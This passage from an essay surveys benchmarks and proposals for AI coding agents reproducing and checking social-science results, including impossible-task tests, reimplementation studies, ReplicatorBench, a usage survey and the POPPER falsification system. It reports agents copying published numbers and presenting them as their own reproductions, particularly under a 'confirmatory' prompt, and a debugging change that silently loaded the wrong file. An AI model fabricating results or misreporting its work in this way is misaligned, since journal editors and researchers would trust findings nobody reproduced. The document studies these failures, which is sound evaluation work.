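The ten impossible tasks test whether an agent will report that it can't reproduce a result. Alizadeh and colleagues ran them under three conditions. In the first, the agents had only the code and data. In the second, they also had the published paper. In the third, they had the paper and a "confirmatory" prompt to explore defensible alternatives and select the results closest to the published ones.

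| What the agent received | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 100% | 100% |
| Code, data and paper | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Code, data, paper and confirmatory prompt | 70.0% | 60.0% |

The percentages are shares of correct responses. When the agents were wrong, they tended to copy numbers from the paper and present them as their own results. A journal editor would then read that a finding had been reproduced even though nobody could have reproduced it.

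Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the fall to 70% and 60% to the confirmatory prompt. The table supports this for Codex, but Claude Code did slightly better with the prompt than with the paper alone, so having the paper seems to have caused its errors. Every figure is imprecise because there were only ten tasks, each run three times. Still, an agent that never saw the published numbers couldn't copy them, and it got all ten tasks right in every run.

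The same prompt raised Codex's score on the full set of tasks from 62.1% to 74.1%, and Codex almost stopped giving up. Pressure to match the paper made it persist on possible tasks, but also made it invent answers to impossible ones. An overall accuracy score would not have revealed the invented answers, because impossible tasks make up less than 5% of the total.

### Rewriting the analysis from its description

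Rerunning a paper's original code repeats its bugs, so a stricter test is to write new code from the paper's description of its methods. In April 2026, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues had agents do this for 48 economics and political science papers in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*. People had already confirmed that the original code reproduced the results. A language model extracted a description of each paper's methods and removed the numbers from its tables. The agents then received the description, the blank tables and the data, but not the paper or its code. In early trials, agents that could see the results had often copied them.

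The three best agents got the sign of a regression coefficient right more than 85% of the time. Guessing "positive" every time would have scored 68%. The best agent, GPT-5.4 running in the open-source system OpenCode, got 91% of the signs right, and more than 80% of its coefficients fell within the original 95% confidence intervals.

These figures cover only the coefficients that the agent produced. GPT-5.4 in OpenCode produced 81% of the published coefficients and got the sign right for 91% of those, or about 74% of all the published coefficients (0.91 × 0.81).

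The confidence interval is also a lenient standard. It allows for chance differences between samples, but the agents had the same data as the original researchers, so a faithful reimplementation should match almost exactly. Suppose the published estimate has a z-score of 2.5 (p = 0.012) and the agent's estimate is 1.9 standard errors lower. The agent's estimate counts as a match, but if its standard error is the same, its z-score is 0.6 and its p-value is 0.55. Only 43% of the best agent's coefficients were within 2% of the published values.

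Kohler and colleagues also ran two of the agents three times on 20 papers. The overall grade for a table rarely changed much, but about half of the individual coefficients differed significantly between two runs of the same agent.

Another agent traced the discrepancies to their causes. It attributed the largest share to the papers, whose descriptions were incomplete or didn't match their own code, and the next largest to the agents. In one case, a paper didn't explain how its data recorded political parties. Claude Code assumed that 100 meant Democrat, while GPT-5.4 in OpenCode correctly assumed that 200 did. The exact shares are uncertain because a language model did the tracing, but the astronomers' missing parallax correction was the same kind of gap.

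### Results that should fail

Every paper in the 48-paper test was known to reproduce, so an agent that expected success was always right. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) used 39 studies from the SCORE programme that human teams had tried to replicate with new data. Twenty attempts met the criterion for success, usually a significant effect in the original direction, and 19 didn't. The agent had to write a plan, analyse the new data and decide whether the original claim had held up.

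The best model, GPT-5, agreed with the human verdict on 30 of the 39 studies (77%, 95% confidence interval about 62% to 87%). Always answering "replicated" would have scored 51%, and the smaller GPT-5-mini scored 49%. In this test, the agents had the new data and the human team's code, which they translated into Python. When GPT-5 had to write the code itself, it agreed with the human verdict less often.

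Nguyen and colleagues don't give a separate score for the studies that failed to replicate, and that score matters most for catching errors. Their precision and recall figures are consistent with 14 right answers out of 21 for one outcome and 16 out of 18 for the other, although they report a split of 20 and 19. The figures don't show which outcome is which, so GPT-5 may have recognised either two thirds of the failures or nearly nine tenths of them.

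One error shows how an agent's debugging can hide a problem. GPT-4o was translating a script from R to Python, and the Python version crashed because it didn't load the data. The agent added a line to load a file called data_clean, but the original script used data_clean_5pct. Both files existed, so the program ran without an error message and gave the wrong answer. Anyone who re-ran it would have got the same result, but they could have found the mistake in seconds by comparing the file names in the two scripts.

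Finding suitable new data was even harder. When agents had to search the web for it, the best agent found at least one required source for 63% of the studies and every required source for only 16%.

### Why a matching number isn't enough

The randomised trial provides the clearest evidence that a published result can reproduce and still be wrong. Its 12 papers had known coding errors, yet the organisers reproduced the chosen results from all of them with only minor adjustments, such as changing file paths. Most human teams also reproduced the results, in about an hour and a half, but missed most of the errors during the rest of the day.

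Writing new code from the paper's description catches some errors that rerunning the old code can't, such as a step in the code that contradicts the paper. But it won't catch a mistake that the paper describes accurately. For example, an agent that followed an accurate description of the ordinary test in the clinic trial would get the same wrong p-value.

A mismatch can be equally misleading, because if the original code has a bug and the agent correctly follows the paper, the benchmark counts the agent's answer as wrong. New data don't settle the matter either, since a biased method can give the same biased answer twice. The Center for Open Science, which helped create ReplicatorBench, is developing a separate benchmark for robustness, which tests whether results hold when the same data are analysed in other justifiable ways.

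None of these benchmarks tests the part of the trial that people found hardest, which was reading someone else's code and finding the mistake that makes a number wrong. They test only whether an agent can obtain a number or a verdict. High scores on SocSci-Repro-Bench therefore don't show that agents now catch errors better than people.

### What researchers do in practice

Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists from February and March 2026. Although 81% had used AI in their research, only 20% used a coding agent more than once a week. The figure was 39% among economists and 6% in public health. Of the agent users, 97% had AI write code for data analysis. Anthropic sells the most popular of these agents and recruited respondents by offering access to it, so actual use was probably lower at the time, though it has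 probably risen since.

The published results suggest where checking is likely to be weak, though they don't cover how these researchers check the code. More than a quarter of doctoral students and postdocs used agents weekly, over twice the rate among tenured professors, so the heaviest users tend to have the least experience of reviewing other people's analyses. Agent users had also posted about 75% more working papers over the previous six months than others in the same field and career stage, but hadn't submitted significantly more papers to journals. Working papers appear before peer review, so their readers may be the first outsiders to check them. The survey can't show that agents caused the difference in working papers, because productive researchers may adopt new tools sooner.

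Some journals employ data editors who check that a paper's code produces its results. Brodeur and colleagues cite an average cost of about $365 per study at ten leading economics journals, and about $750 per article for the American Economic Association's data editors. Agents could take over much of this work. In the 48-paper test, a reimplementation took between 8 and 35 minutes on average, depending on the agent, and cost between $0.93 and $7.54 where Kohler and colleagues could measure it. The most accurate agent was also the slowest and most expensive, but a journal could run it on about 48 papers for the $365 cost of one human check. The journal could use the savings to pay people to look for errors that remain even when the results can be reproduced.

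### Trying to break the claim

Faster analysis also creates more work for checkers. A person who spent only ten minutes on each of the 166 data analyses in an average Kosmos investigation would need about 28 hours to check them. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Dionizije Fa and Marko Culjak argue that agents can now produce publishable claims from existing data faster than scientists can verify them. The time an analysis took used to limit the number of claims, but agents have removed that limit.

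Fa and Culjak propose a "falsification-first" standard, under which an agent should seriously try to refute any agent's finding from existing data before anyone accepts it. It would look for alternative explanations, such as confounding or measurement error, and run the tests most likely to refute the claim. Authors would publish these attempts with the result and submit code that runs, and reviewers would use their own agents to challenge the main conclusion. Researchers have long known that they should do this, but each extra check took time they could use for the next paper. If an agent can produce an analysis with little time or effort, it can attempt a refutation just as easily. Findings that survived would still be hypotheses until an experiment confirmed them.

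Fa and Culjak gave two agents the same American health survey to show how easily agents can produce conflicting findings. One had to find that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, the other had to find no association, and both succeeded. The first reported that symptom scores fell by 0.045 points on a 27-point scale for every extra 10 nmol/L of vitamin D (95% confidence interval 0.023 to 0.068, p = 0.0006). The second reported a rise of 0.0005 points per 1 nmol/L (p = 0.855).

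The two results conflict less than they seem to. In the first agent's units, the second estimate is a rise of 0.005 points, with an interval from a fall of 0.050 to a rise of 0.060. The first agent's estimate lies inside that interval, so the second analysis was too imprecise to contradict it. Much of the difference also came from the instructions, which told the first agent to use the survey's weights and adjust for income, education and other factors, and the second to ignore the survey's design and adjust for little more than age and sex. The example still supports the proposal, because a reader who saw only one of the reports would not know that the other analysis was possible. An effect of 0.045 points is also tiny, whatever its p-value.

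### The evidence from POPPER

Fa and Culjak cite the POPPER system as evidence that agents can already test claims in this way. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which has two main agents. One proposes a test after reading a hypothesis and the column names of the available datasets, but not the data. The other runs the test and reports a p-value. The system repeats this until it has enough evidence or runs out of attempts.

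Running tests until one succeeds would normally produce many false positives. POPPER avoids this by converting each p-value to an e-value, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. In the published example, the conversion fits this formula:

e = 1 / (2√p)

The system multiplies the e-values together and accepts the hypothesis if the product reaches 10. When the null hypothesis is true, the product also averages at most 1, so it reaches 10 at most one time in ten. This holds even if the system stops as soon as the product reaches 10, as long as each p-value is valid given the earlier results.

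The example tests whether the gene ZAP70 regulates interleukin-2, an immune signal. The first p-value was 1.0, which gives an e-value of 0.5. The second was 0.0088, which gives an e-value of 5.33 and brings the product to 2.67. The third test failed to run, and the fourth gave a p-value of 0.00047, or an e-value of 23.1. The published product is 30.8, which is consistent with the system having counted the failed test as another 0.5. POPPER accepted the hypothesis because the product was above 10. The method is cautious, since two p-values of 0.05 give a product of only 5.

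Huang and colleagues tested POPPER on data they had shuffled to remove any real relationship. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it accepted between 8% and 10% of the false hypotheses across three collections, close to the intended limit of 10%. Combining the p-values with a standard method instead raised the rate to between 17% and 31%. POPPER accepted about 60% of the hypotheses that the researchers counted as true. Nine biologists and bioinformaticians doing the same kind of task had similar rates, and POPPER was 9.7 times faster, though nine people are too few to show that the two are equally accurate. The false positive rate also depended heavily on the model, reaching 78% on one collection with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku.

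This is good evidence that a well-designed procedure can limit false positives due to chance, but weaker evidence for the falsification-first standard, because POPPER is designed to refute the null hypothesis, not the researcher's claim. A small p-value counts as support for the claim, as in an ordinary significance test. Shuffled data also contain no confounding, so the test can't show whether POPPER would reject a claim based on a real correlation with the wrong explanation. The statistical safeguards also didn't prevent familiar mistakes. When Huang and colleagues sorted POPPER's failures by cause, misinterpreted p-values made up the largest group, at 35.9%.

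### The price of a refutation

The computing costs little. Gao and Xiao's agents mapped the alternative analyses of a published study for under $100, and the random-gene audit of Kosmos, which is close to what Fa and Culjak have in mind, also needed little computing. Deciding what a failed test means is harder, as the misreading of four cell lines in the Kosmos audit showed.

An agent that runs enough tests of a true claim will usually find one that fails to support it. If each reasonable test has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and the agent runs ten independent tests, the chance that at least one is not significant is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. An agent that reports only that test has p-hacked toward a null result. When Balani and Panda asked a model for harsh criticism, it made a similar mistake by dismissing a clear effect.

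A fair attempt at refutation therefore needs the same protections as a fair attempt at discovery. Someone has to specify in advance which tests could refute the claim and how large an effect each could detect, and the agent has to report all of them. A reviewer could use logs to confirm that it did, just as logs helped the AI reviewer of machine-learning papers find discarded runs. Fa and Culjak don't test their standard on a set of true and false claims, so its error rates are unknown. A trial like the one with the 103 teams could measure them. Some reviewers would see the paper with an agent's attempted refutations, and others would see only the paper. The researchers would then count the planted errors each group found and the sound results each group rejected.
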